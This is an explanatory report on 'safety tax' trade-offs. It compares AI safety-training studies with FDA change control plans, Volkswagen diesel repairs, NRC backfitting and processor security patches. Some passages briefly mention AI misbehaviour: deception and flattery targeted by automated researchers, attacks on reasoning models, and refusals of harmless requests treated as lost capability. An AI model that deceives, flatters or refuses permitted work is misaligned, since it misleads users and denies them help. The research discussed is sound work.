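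### Safety training and the alignment tax

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or safety tax. For reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from just before safety training to just after. If performance stays the same or improves, there is no tax.

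*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of the problem to 2021. OpenAI encountered it in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human judgements of its answers. People preferred InstructGPT's answers, but it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, which was to predict ordinary text.

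Another remedy is model merging, in which engineers combine the parameters of different versions of a model, such as those from before and after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging worked best of several methods in an early systematic study, though a slight loss remained.

The loss can be much larger in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from an ordinary language model, on 1,000 safety examples, and compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning in every example was the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The SafeChain examples contained long reasoning about each request before the answer.

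The researchers measured average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests. They also asked each version 1,000 harmful questions and used another AI model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

| Version | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model, before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
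| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy to below what it was before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy by only 7 points but left the model answering almost a third of the harmful questions. A company would have to choose SafeChain if it could accept losing at most 10 points of accuracy, or DirectRefusal if it needed the model to answer fewer than 5% of harmful questions.

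The loss depends on the model, as results for two other reasoning models show. On graduate-level science questions, SafeChain reduced a DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point, possibly because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. The share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. For the other model, LIMO, accuracy fell by 8 points and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. That fix would not be justified under any regression limit, because users would lose performance without gaining protection.

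The exact percentages deserve some caution. One of the three tests, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so the fall from 40% to 30% after SafeChain amounts to three answers. The harmful questions also vary in seriousness, and one of the paper's examples is a request for a Spanish swear word. The researchers didn't test whether the trained models refused harmless questions, which would be another loss of capability.

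Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their study leaves open whether a loss this large can be avoided. They trained the models only to imitate examples, and acknowledged that reinforcement learning might give different results. They also used only safety examples in the final stage, whereas OpenAI had mixed in other material when training InstructGPT. The DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight processors. The study is good evidence that a quick, crude fix can do a lot of damage, but weaker evidence of what a careful one would do.

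### Looking for a better training method

A company that accepts a loss in performance may still look for a method that causes less of it. Several newer studies try to reduce the loss for reasoning models. One method described in *Mitigating Safety Tax* freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning, so safety training can't change them. *SAVeR²* begins with examples of reasoning about safety, selects training questions of moderate difficulty, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

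*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) builds on the finding that a model can become less safe when it writes out its reasoning. The paper describes using a small classifier during training to teach the model to recognise a dangerous request before it begins to reason. It reports that far fewer attacks succeeded and that the model's reasoning ability did not decline. The ability claim depends on how small a loss the tests could detect.

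AI may greatly reduce the effort needed to find better methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

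On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans were paid $150 an hour. The comparison favored the agents because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, if a few days of automated search can find a safety fix that reduces performance less, a company has less justification for accepting a large loss, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

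The study also had a rule for rejecting methods that did too much damage. The evaluators compared each new model with the original on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They rejected the agents' method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's.

That is more lenient than a non-inferiority test, because a method passes unless the tests prove a loss. On a test with 500 questions, for example, a fall from 70% to 62% would pass, because the two intervals would just overlap. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods for each problem and ranked them by their safety scores. With that many candidates, a method that improved safety through a real but undetected loss of ability could easily rank first.

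## How regulators set limits for medical software, diesel cars and nuclear plants

AI companies set their own limits, run their own tests and judge the results. Regulators of medical software, diesel cars and nuclear plants divide those jobs between a company and an outside authority. Germany and the United States handled the repair of Volkswagen's diesel cars so differently that the table has a separate column for each.

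| | Medical software (US) | Diesel repairs (Germany) | Diesel repairs (US) | Nuclear plants (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the change | The manufacturer | Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Usually the regulator's staff |
| Who approves it | FDA | The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) | Federal and Californian environmental regulators, under a court settlement | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
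| What they measure | Performance, against limits fixed in advance | Emissions, fuel consumption, power, torque and noise | Emissions, plus side effects that Volkswagen must disclose | The gain in safety, against costs that include lost operating time |
| What happens if the change fails | The manufacturer does not install it | Volkswagen has to rework the repair | Owners can still sell the car back | The NRC cannot impose it as a safety improvement |

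### Medical software: approving changes in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for manufacturers of AI software, who may want to retrain it whenever they have new data. Since December 2022, the law has allowed FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and if FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

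FDA's current advice on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). In the December 2024 edition, FDA recommended that a plan have three parts.

The first part describes the changes. It should list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It should also say how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

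The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update. For each change, the manufacturer names the measurements and statistical tests it will use and sets acceptance criteria, which are the results a new version must achieve. A criterion that allows some loss of performance works as a regression limit. The manufacturer must also keep the test data separate from the training data, so that the test measures how the software performs on data it wasn't trained on.

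In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of all the changes.

FDA also guards against gradual decline by asking the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the last version and the original device as it was before any changes under the plan. However, if the manufacturer later applies for a new clearance and FDA grants it, the modified device can serve as the comparison for future products. Performance could therefore still slip from one clearance to the next, although FDA would have a chance to notice each time.

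If a new version fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if, say, somebody loaded the wrong files, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to look for an excuse to retest. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application. Selling a device that breaches the plan is generally illegal, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

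FDA's guidance includes a hypothetical example that closely resembles an AI filter. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained software must significantly reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

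FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original software catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. A retrained version catches 89.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from −0.6 to 1.6 points. The whole interval is below the margin, so the retrained version passes if it also gives significantly fewer false alarms.

In this example, the change improves convenience and the margin protects safety, so an AI company could use it as a model for loosening a filter. The company could require the looser setting to block significantly fewer harmless requests while keeping any rise in missed attacks within a margin. For a safety fix, it would swap the two tests, requiring the fix to stop significantly more attacks while limiting any rise in refusals of harmless requests.

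### The limits in one approved plan

The French company Therapixel makes MammoScreen, software that helps radiologists by marking suspicious areas on mammograms and scoring them from one to ten. In July 2025, the FDA cleared the fourth version, which already worked with Hologic X-ray machines, together with a plan for adding machines from GE and possibly other makers (FDA, 2025). Supporting another machine is not a safety fix, but the plan is useful here because its numerical limits are public.

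The limits use a measure called AUC, the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen mammogram that shows cancer than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Perfect software would have an AUC of 1, and software that guessed would have an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0.89 means the software ranks about 89 of every 100 such pairs of mammograms correctly.

To add GE machines without retraining the software, Therapixel has to show that it works almost as well on GE images as on Hologic images. The table gives the limits for whole examinations, taken from the copy of the clearance that Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, posted online.

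| Version and images used as the baseline | Baseline AUC | 95% confidence interval | Therapixel must rule out a loss greater than |
|---|---|---|---|
| MammoScreen 1, standard 2D images | 0.89 | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MammoScreen 2, 3D images with either type of 2D image | 0.89 | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MammoScreen 3, 3D and standard 2D images, plus the patient's earlier images | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.94 | 0.02 |
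| MammoScreen 3, 3D and synthetic 2D images, plus the patient's earlier images | 0.89 | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.05 |

Suppose the software's AUC is 0.885 on GE images and 0.89 on Hologic images, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.018 to 0.008. The software passes because the data rule out a loss of more than 0.02.

The last row allows a much larger loss than the others, and the reason seems to be statistical. The plan has 15 limits of this kind, covering whole examinations, single breasts and individual findings. Each equals the baseline AUC minus the lower bound of its confidence interval. In the last row, that is 0.89 minus 0.84, or 0.05.

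Therapixel therefore appears to have based the limits on how precisely it had measured the old performance, rather than on how much loss would be acceptable for patients. Limits set this way become looser when a company measures its baseline less precisely. In a drug trial, by contrast, uncertainty about the old drug's effect makes the largest permissible margin smaller. An AI company that copied Therapixel's method could loosen its limits by testing its current model on fewer requests.

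For machines from other manufacturers, which do require retraining, the plan has a second type of limit, for paired comparisons. The lower end of the new AUC's own confidence interval has to stay above a floor, usually 0.05 below the baseline. With a baseline of 0.89, the floor is 0.84, so an AUC of 0.86 with an interval from 0.845 to 0.875 would pass even though it is 0.03 below the baseline.

If the software doesn't perform well enough on GE images as it is, the plan allows Therapixel to retrain it and try again under the second set of rules. The company must email users at least two weeks before any update, and users can opt out during that time.

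In June 2026, the FDA cleared MammoScreen 5 for use with both GE and Hologic machines, and the clearance included no new plan (FDA, 2026). The published summary shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check whether a product has met its limit. Therapixel's stated aim was non-inferiority in several new uses, but the summary gives the acceptance criterion as a confidence interval entirely above zero, which would require the software to do better in the new uses than in the old ones.

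Several of the reported results do not meet that criterion, so the summary, taken literally, implies that FDA cleared software that failed its own test. For example, when the software compared a standard mammogram with an earlier 3D scan, its AUC was 0.005 lower than with no earlier scan, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.004. The very small p-values beside these results make sense only if Therapixel tested against a margin, so the summary probably misstates the criterion.

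FDA's procedure relies heavily on the manufacturer, which runs the tests itself and normally does not send FDA the results before releasing an update. If Therapixel later applies for a new clearance, it must summarise its changes, but FDA does not intend to reassess whether changes that followed the plan were adequate. Approval in advance saves a lot of time, since FDA took 216 days to clear MammoScreen 4.

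### Diesel repairs in Germany

Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software for cheating on emissions tests. The software detected the official laboratory test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. On the road, the engine returned a smaller share of its exhaust gas to the cylinders. Recirculating exhaust lowers the combustion temperature, which reduces emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs. But it can also increase soot, wear and fuel consumption.

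The KBA ordered Volkswagen to recall about 2.4 million cars in Germany. Volkswagen designed the repairs, which for most engines were new software, and the KBA approved them model by model from early 2016. In its approvals, the KBA recorded that the cars met the emission limits and that it had found no unlawful defeat devices (mechanisms that weaken emission controls in normal use). It also recorded that fuel consumption matched Volkswagen's original figures and that power, maximum torque and noise had not changed. Owners who refused the repair risked losing the right to drive the car.

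As written, this was the strictest of the decision rules, because it allowed no loss. But the official fuel figures came from the laboratory test, during which the cheating software had already put the engine in its cleaner mode. When the KBA checked a repaired car against those figures, it was comparing one clean mode with another. It therefore could not tell how much performance owners had lost on the road.

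Other evidence suggests the difference could be noticeable. In October 2015, before any repairs were available, the American magazine Consumer Reports kept two Volkswagen Jettas in test mode while driving them. The older car's highway fuel economy fell from 50 to 46 miles per gallon, and its time to reach 60 miles per hour rose from 9.9 to 10.5 seconds. The newer car's fuel economy fell from 53 to 50 miles per gallon, and it was only a tenth of a second slower. These were American models with different emission equipment, and Volkswagen's engineers could adjust more than the exhaust flow when they designed the repairs, so the figures do not measure what German owners lost.

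The repairs cut emissions of nitrogen oxides from the affected Volkswagen engines by roughly a third, according to roadside measurements of passing cars in Britain that Stuart Grange and colleagues at the University of York reported in 2020. Emissions would have fallen much further if the repaired cars had met the legal limit on the road.

One reason was the new software's "thermal window". Exhaust recirculation worked fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C, and it also dropped at altitudes above 1,000 metres. The official test was run in a laboratory at 20 to 30°C, so a car could pass it without leaving the window. The KBA accepted thermal windows as a way to protect the engine.

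In July 2022, however, in three Austrian cases about cars with the new software, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such a temperature window was a defeat device. A manufacturer could use one only to prevent sudden damage serious enough to make driving dangerous, and only if no other technical solution existed. Even then, the device was unlawful if it would be active for most of the year under normal driving conditions. Average temperatures in Austria and Germany are well below 15°C, so that limit was hard to meet. The court added that the same rules applied whether the device was in the car from the start or was added during a later repair.

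Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, sued over the KBA's 2016 approval of the new software for a Golf model. In November 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the group had the right to challenge the KBA's approvals. The administrative court in Schleswig ruled the approval unlawful in February 2023, and a higher court in the same state rejected appeals by the KBA and Volkswagen in September 2025. In a separate case in August 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a manufacturer could not escape liability to car buyers merely because an authority had approved the device.

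Courts were still finding fault with the repairs nearly ten years after the KBA began approving them. The thermal window served two reasonable aims, protecting the engine and keeping the car's performance unchanged, but it did so partly by giving up some of the pollution reduction the repair was meant to achieve. The KBA's checks missed much of this because they relied on the laboratory test that Volkswagen had already learned to beat.

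### Diesel repairs in the United States

In Volkswagen's 2016 settlement for about 475,000 cars with 2-litre engines, American regulators accepted that no practical repair could bring the cars fully up to the original emission standards without harming the way they drove and taking too long. The federal Environmental Protection Agency and the California Air Resources Board therefore set weaker standards for repaired cars. Volkswagen proposed a repair for each group of engines, and the two agencies decided whether to approve it.

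Before choosing a repair, owners received a description of its expected effects, including those on fuel economy, performance and noise. They could instead sell the car back to Volkswagen at its pre-scandal value. Either way they received compensation, usually between about $5,100 and $10,000. The settlement for cars with 3-litre engines also provided extra money if a repair reduced fuel economy, power or torque by more than a stated amount. This regression limit was unusual because exceeding it cost Volkswagen money but did not block the repair.

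Because the pollution had also affected people who didn't own a Volkswagen, the settlement required the company to pay $2.7 billion into a fund for projects to reduce nitrogen oxides, such as replacing old buses and trucks. The company also had to repair or remove from the road at least 85% of the affected 2-litre cars by mid-2019, or pay more for every percentage point it fell short.

In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reported that more than 86% of the owners who had completed the process had returned their cars. Owners had reasons to do so even if they did not dislike the repairs. The buyback price was generous, some repairs were not ready when owners had to decide, and many people may have stopped trusting the company. The option to return the car meant that an owner who cared a lot about fuel economy did not have to accept the regulator's view of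 how much loss was tolerable.

German owners generally had no such option. Many had to sue for compensation, and in 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set damages at 5% to 15% of the purchase price for people who had unknowingly bought a car with an unlawful device. The American approach was quicker and more open about the losses, but very expensive. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on the 2-litre settlement alone.

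### Nuclear plants: the regulator has to justify the change

Operators build nuclear plants to the standards of the time, and the NRC may later want them to add equipment or change procedures. The NRC calls this backfitting. In the 1970s and 1980s, plant owners complained that constant new demands were expensive and sometimes did little for safety. The backfit rule, section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations, limits such demands.

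Under this rule, the NRC has to show that a backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of the public, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. A change that barely improves safety fails this test however cheap it is, and a substantial improvement can still fail if it is extremely expensive.

The costs include installation, maintenance and any time the plant spends shut down. The rule explicitly includes lost electricity because it is the plant's equivalent of a capability regression. A safety fix can also create new dangers, so the NRC has to consider whether a change would expose workers to radiation or make the plant more complicated to run.

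The rule exempts a change from the cost test if a plant needs it to comply with its licence, existing rules or its own written commitments, if it is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or if it results from redefining what adequate protection means. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version because it could have allowed the NRC to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988.

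If two methods would both provide adequate protection, the plant's owner can still usually choose the cheaper one. This approach combines two of the decision rules, meeting a required safety level at the least cost and weighing benefit against cost for anything beyond it.

The exemptions matter a great deal in practice because they remove the hardest part of the NRC's task, and their boundaries are open to dispute. The NRC has never defined adequate protection by a single number. In 2015 its staff told the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois to correct a problem with certain safety valves, and argued that no cost analysis was needed because this was a matter of compliance. The owner, Exelon, appealed. A review panel found that the staff had approved the plants' approach years earlier and were now applying a new interpretation, and in 2016 the NRC's top staff official withdrew the demand.

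### What a unit of radiation is worth

To compare safety with cost, the NRC puts a money value on radiation dose. The unit is the person-rem, which could be one person receiving a dose of one rem or ten people receiving a tenth of a rem each. The NRC multiplies the value it assigns to preventing one death by the estimated chance that one rem will cause a fatal cancer. In 2022 it used $9 million and 0.00058:

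$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220

The NRC rounded this to $5,200 per person-rem, replacing the $2,000 it had set in 1995. It had kept the same official exchange rate between safety and money for 27 years, while the cost of equipment rose with inflation. An AI company that fixed the number of refusals it considered as bad as one attack would need to review that number far more often.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster led to a debate over whether American reactors should have filtered vents. In an accident, operators may have to release gas from the containment, the structure around the reactor, to stop it from bursting. A filter on the vent would trap much of the radioactive material. In November 2012, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended requiring filtered vents at 31 American reactors similar to those at Fukushima, at a cost of roughly $15 million each.

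At the $2,000 per person-rem then in use, a filter would have to prevent an expected 7,500 person-rem to pay for itself through avoided radiation alone. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a severe accident would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem, the filter would prevent nearly all of it, and the reactor had 20 years left to run. The filter would be worth its cost if the chance of such an accident was at least 0.15% over the 20 years, or about 1 in 13,000 per year. At $5,200 per person-rem, the chance would only need to be about 1 in 35,000 per year.

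The NRC's actual calculations also discounted future benefits and counted avoided property damage. But the staff could not show through numbers alone that the filters were worth the money, so they relied partly on qualitative arguments, especially the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection in case the estimates are wrong.

In 2013 the NRC's commissioners required vents that would keep working during a severe accident, a much cheaper measure than filters, and asked for further study of filtering. In 2015 they ended work on a filtering rule without ordering filters. Supporters of the decision could cite the very low estimated risk. Critics could reply that the people who calculate such risks had not expected three reactors to melt down at Fukushima, and that several European countries had installed filters.

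### Changes to the nuclear rules in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the NRC has been revising many of its regulations in response to orders from President Donald Trump. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) reported that in December the NRC proposed expiry dates for several regulations it considered obsolete. One of them requires designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large aircraft crash. According to Nuclear News, the NRC had reconsidered this rule and concluded that the safety gain for future reactors would not justify the cost. Regulators can therefore use cost-benefit reasoning to remove existing safety requirements as well as to limit new ones.

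A much larger proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, followed on 1 July 2026. NRC (2026) called it the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades. One of the president's orders had required the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. In response, the proposal includes new thresholds for changes that the agency initiates during construction and operation. They would apply to plants that use a certified design or a manufacturing licence under two newer licensing systems. The proposal's list of major provisions does not include a change to section 50.109.

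Plant owners can already make some changes without the NRC's approval if these cause no more than a minimal increase in risk. The NRC's proposal would also let them use numerical risk estimates to show this. That could make decisions more consistent, but the result would depend on the quality of the owner's risk model. The agency estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year.

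### What an AI company could adopt

These procedures rest on different assumptions about what a regulator can know and whom it can trust. The FDA assumes that a manufacturer can predict its changes and will report its test results honestly. The KBA assumed that a laboratory test represented ordinary driving, even though the scandal had involved cars that behaved differently in the two. The American settlement was based on the assumption that money could compensate for lost performance. The NRC presumes that existing plants are safe enough, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants a change.

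The NRC's presumption is the hardest to apply to AI. Reactor designers have decades of operating experience, but an AI company may discover a serious way around its safeguards a week after releasing a model. If its safety team had to prove a substantial and cost-justified benefit before every fix, many urgent fixes would come too late. The exemption for adequate protection is more useful. A company could set a required level of protection for a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and weigh benefit against cost for everything else.

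The FDA's change control plans would be fairly easy to copy. An AI company could publish the kinds of adjustment it expects to make to a filter, set a limit on extra refusals for each, and promise not to release a version that exceeds the limit. It should base the limits on how much loss users can tolerate, and not derive them from the uncertainty in its own measurements as Therapixel seems to have done.

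Letting users opt out, as Therapixel does, would rarely work for a filter against misuse, because attackers would opt out. Advance notice and exemptions for vetted users are better options there. Opting out makes more sense for changes that protect the user, such as a fix that stops a model from giving reckless financial advice.

The main lesson of the German repairs is that companies should test a fix under the conditions in which people use the product, and compare the results with what users had before, not with an official score. They should also check for losses in anything they haven't promised to protect. Engineers who have to keep a model's benchmark scores unchanged may be tempted to weaken a safeguard in situations the benchmarks don't cover, such as very long conversations or less common languages.

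A company could follow the American settlement and pay customers for what they lose. When a new filter makes a subscription much less useful to biologists, the company could tell them what to expect and offer a refund. Refunds would help the people who lose most and give the company a financial reason to make its filters more precise. They would not help free users or anyone harmed by an attack that a weaker filter let through, so they could only supplement a limit.

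AI companies most clearly lack an outside body that approves the limit. A company can't create legal powers like those of the FDA and the NRC, but it could ask an independent evaluator to approve its limits in advance and publish any disagreement. The diesel cases suggest that one approving body may not be enough. The KBA was independent of Volkswagen but still approved repairs that courts later found unlawful. Those errors came to light because car owners and an environmental group could challenge them in court.

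## Processor security patches that slowed computers and were reversed

Chip makers and operating-system developers decide among themselves how much a processor security patch may slow computers, often on public mailing lists. No regulator approves the slowdown. Since 2018, chip makers and developers have withdrawn or narrowed several patches that made computers unstable or slow.

### Why the patches slowed computers down

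Modern processors gain much of their speed from speculative execution. When the next step depends on a result that hasn't arrived, the processor predicts the result, continues, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in this technique. Discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip, and an attacker can reconstruct secrets such as passwords by timing how quickly the chip fetches different data. Meltdown let a program read the operating system's memory, while Spectre let an attacker trick another program into exposing its own. Engineers couldn't change the circuits in chips already sold, so they could only make the chips predict less, clear the records used for predictions, or separate programs from the operating system more strictly, each of which slows the computer.

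The slowdown depended heavily on the work. SecurityWeek reported that in Intel's own tests, the first patches slowed PCs by 2% to 14% and typical server calculations by 0% to 2%. In Intel's storage results, reported by Redmond Channel Partner (2018), one test lost 18% of its throughput when the processor was fully loaded, but only 2% with a mix of reading and writing. A second test ran up to 25% slower in one configuration and no slower in another. Storage work can slow down badly because it calls on the operating system constantly, and every call crosses the boundary that the patches strengthened. PC Invasion quoted Microsoft's advice to weigh security against performance for each Windows server, according to the risk that it would run untrusted code.

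### Intel's faulty microcode

The fix for Spectre variant 2 included new microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its manufacturer can update. On 11 January 2018, eight days after confirming the flaws, Intel said the update was making computers with older chips reboot more often. By 17 January it had reproduced the fault and found similar behaviour on newer chips, according to PC Perspective's *Intel Responds to Reboot Issues with Meltdown and Spectre Updates* (2018). On 22 January it told customers, computer makers and cloud providers to stop installing the update. Fortune's *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018) noted that the reboots were a separate problem from the slowdowns customers had been complaining about for weeks.

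Intel's advice did not help people who had already installed the microcode. For them, Microsoft issued an emergency update that disabled only the variant 2 protection. Microsoft warned in *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* that unstable systems could lose or corrupt data, and said that as of 25 January it knew of no attacks on customers using this flaw. It also gave advanced users a setting to turn the protection on or off, and recommended turning it back on once Intel had solved the problem. Intel began releasing repaired microcode in February.

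This was a fairly easy decision because the reboots were already happening, the attacks were so far hypothetical, and both companies expected the protection to return.

### STIBP and the argument over the default

Many processor cores can run two programs at once, which Intel calls hyperthreading. The two programs share the circuit that predicts what a program will do next, so a hostile program can train it to make wrong predictions about the other. Linux could already clear the predictor's records when a core switched between programs, but that didn't help while both were running. Intel offered a processor mode, STIBP, that was supposed to stop either program from controlling the other's predictions. *Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018) recounts that kernel developers turned it on by default in the development version of Linux 4.20, then copied the change to four kernel series already in use.

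Reports of slowdowns soon followed. Phoronix's *The Spectre/Meltdown Performance Impact On Linux 4.20* found that with the Spectre and Meltdown protections off, a scientific benchmark ran 22% faster and a set of Java tests ran 5% to 33% faster. A 33% gain means the protections had cut speed by about 25%, because 1/1.33 is about 0.75. The tests turned off all the protections together, so STIBP caused only part of the loss.

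On 18 November, Torvalds (2018) complained in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* that nobody had mentioned how bad the performance impact was. He said some workloads had lost 50% of their performance but did not name them, so that figure is weaker evidence than the published benchmarks. He argued that people who really cared about security had already disabled hyperthreading, which removed the danger, so they gained nothing from STIBP. He said everyone else was losing performance to prevent a theoretical issue. He wanted Linux to warn users once and "default to something that doesn't kill performance", as it had for another processor flaw earlier that year.

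Jiri Kosina (2018), who had written the patch, disagreed with much of this. His benchmarks had been too noisy to show how much it slowed programs, but he recalled published figures of 3% to 20%. He considered the attack no more theoretical than others of its type, because he had seen demonstrations in which code in one browser tab stole private data from another, though he had not seen it done between two programs sharing a core. He also rejected the comparison with the earlier flaw, which mattered mainly to people who needed strict separation between virtual machines, whereas STIBP separated ordinary programs. Removing STIBP would leave users no protection except disabling hyperthreading, which might slow some of their computers even more. Kosina preferred a narrower version that another developer was already writing.

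Two Intel engineers took positions closer to Torvalds's. Arjan van de Ven (2018) said that both Intel and AMD advised against having STIBP on all the time. He called it one of several "expensive big hammers", the only kind of tool that a microcode update could add, and said it was fine for particular programs. AMD had published this advice but Intel had not, and Kosina asked Intel to publish it to prevent a repeat. Andi Kleen (2018) would have removed the code as well as the default. He pointed out that the two programs on a core often belonged to the same security context, which made STIBP useless, and that the patches did not check for this.

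The developers settled on the narrower version. Greg Kroah-Hartman removed the original patch from stable versions because of "major slowdowns" and credited Kosina with reporting the problem. One of the four series no longer received updates, so anyone who stayed on it kept the slow default. The development version also kept STIBP on until 1 December, when the developers merged 28 patches assembled by Thomas Gleixner. Gleixner introduced them as the work of "the performance destruction department", according to Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance*.

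Under the new default, STIBP covered only programs that enabled it and programs running in seccomp, a Linux sandbox that browsers use to contain web pages. The developers narrowed the default again in Linux 5.16, released in January 2022, so that sandboxed programs also had to enable STIBP.

Ingo Molnar (2018), another senior kernel developer, called the original default an oversight and announced that anyone enabling a new protection would have to include performance measurements. That requirement addresses Torvalds's complaint that nobody had discussed the slowdown. It sets no limit, so the maintainers still have to decide case by case whether a slowdown is too large.

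### Downfall: the same loss, a different default

In August 2023 Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, disclosed Downfall, a flaw in several generations of Intel processors that he had reported to Intel a year earlier. It involved the "gather" instruction, which speeds up the collection of data scattered around memory. When the processor ran this instruction ahead of time, it could expose data left behind by another program on the same core. Moghimi used the flaw to steal encryption keys.

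Intel again issued a microcode fix. The company estimated that it could slow some workloads by up to 50%, although programs that rarely used the instruction would slow far less. This time Intel left the protection on by default but let operators switch it off.

Moghimi advised against using that switch, even on machines whose own programs never used "gather". Ordinary tasks such as copying memory use the same internal storage that the attack exposes, and the attacker's own code can supply the "gather" instruction. The safety of switching off the protection therefore depends on whether untrusted code can run on the machine.

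STIBP and the Downfall fix could each reduce performance by about half, but that alone did not decide either case. With STIBP, the developers could protect a few sensitive programs without slowing the rest. The Downfall fix applied to the whole machine, so leaving it off by default to spare the workloads it slowed most would have left everything else on the machine exposed.

### Ubuntu drops its graphics protections

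In 2025 Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, removed Spectre protections from its package of Intel's Compute Runtime. This software lets programs use Intel graphics processors for general calculation. Shane McKee (2025) of Canonical made the change, and Ubuntu accepted it on 6 June for version 25.10.

The security teams at Canonical and Intel agreed to disable Ubuntu's security protections for Intel GPUs. *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025) reproduced their statement, which gave two main reasons. The kernel already protected against Spectre, and the software would warn anyone running a modified kernel without those patches. The teams concluded that the extra layer no longer offered "enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". *Canonical and Intel scrap GPU mitigations* (Fudzilla, 2025) added that the developers knew of no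 exploits and that Intel's own published builds already left the protections out. *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance* (Khan) noted that the change might still open an unknown avenue of attack.

Canonical expected removing the protections to improve performance by up to 20%, which means they had been reducing it by up to about 17%. The 20% figure came from the proposal to remove them, and Canonical had not yet published benchmarks when the news broke. PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs* explained that the gain applied only to Linux programs using OpenCL or Level Zero, two programming interfaces that games do not use.

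McKee's update to make the same change in Ubuntu 24.04, which had been released the year before and was already in use, entered testing on 2 July. Debian (2025), the Linux system on which Ubuntu is based, adopted the change in its development branch in August.

### Faulty fixes and costly fixes

| Fix | Problem | Response | Could users override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's microcode, January 2018 | Faulty: it caused reboots | Intel withdrew it, repaired it and reissued it | Yes, through a Windows setting |
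| STIBP in Linux, November 2018 | Costly: a loss of up to about 50% on some workloads | Developers limited it to selected programs | Yes, for one program or the whole machine |
| Intel's microcode for Downfall, August 2023 | Costly: a loss of up to 50% on some workloads | Intel kept it on by default | Yes, for the whole machine |
| Graphics protections in Ubuntu, June 2025 | Costly: removing them added up to 20% in speed | Canonical removed them | Only by rebuilding the software |

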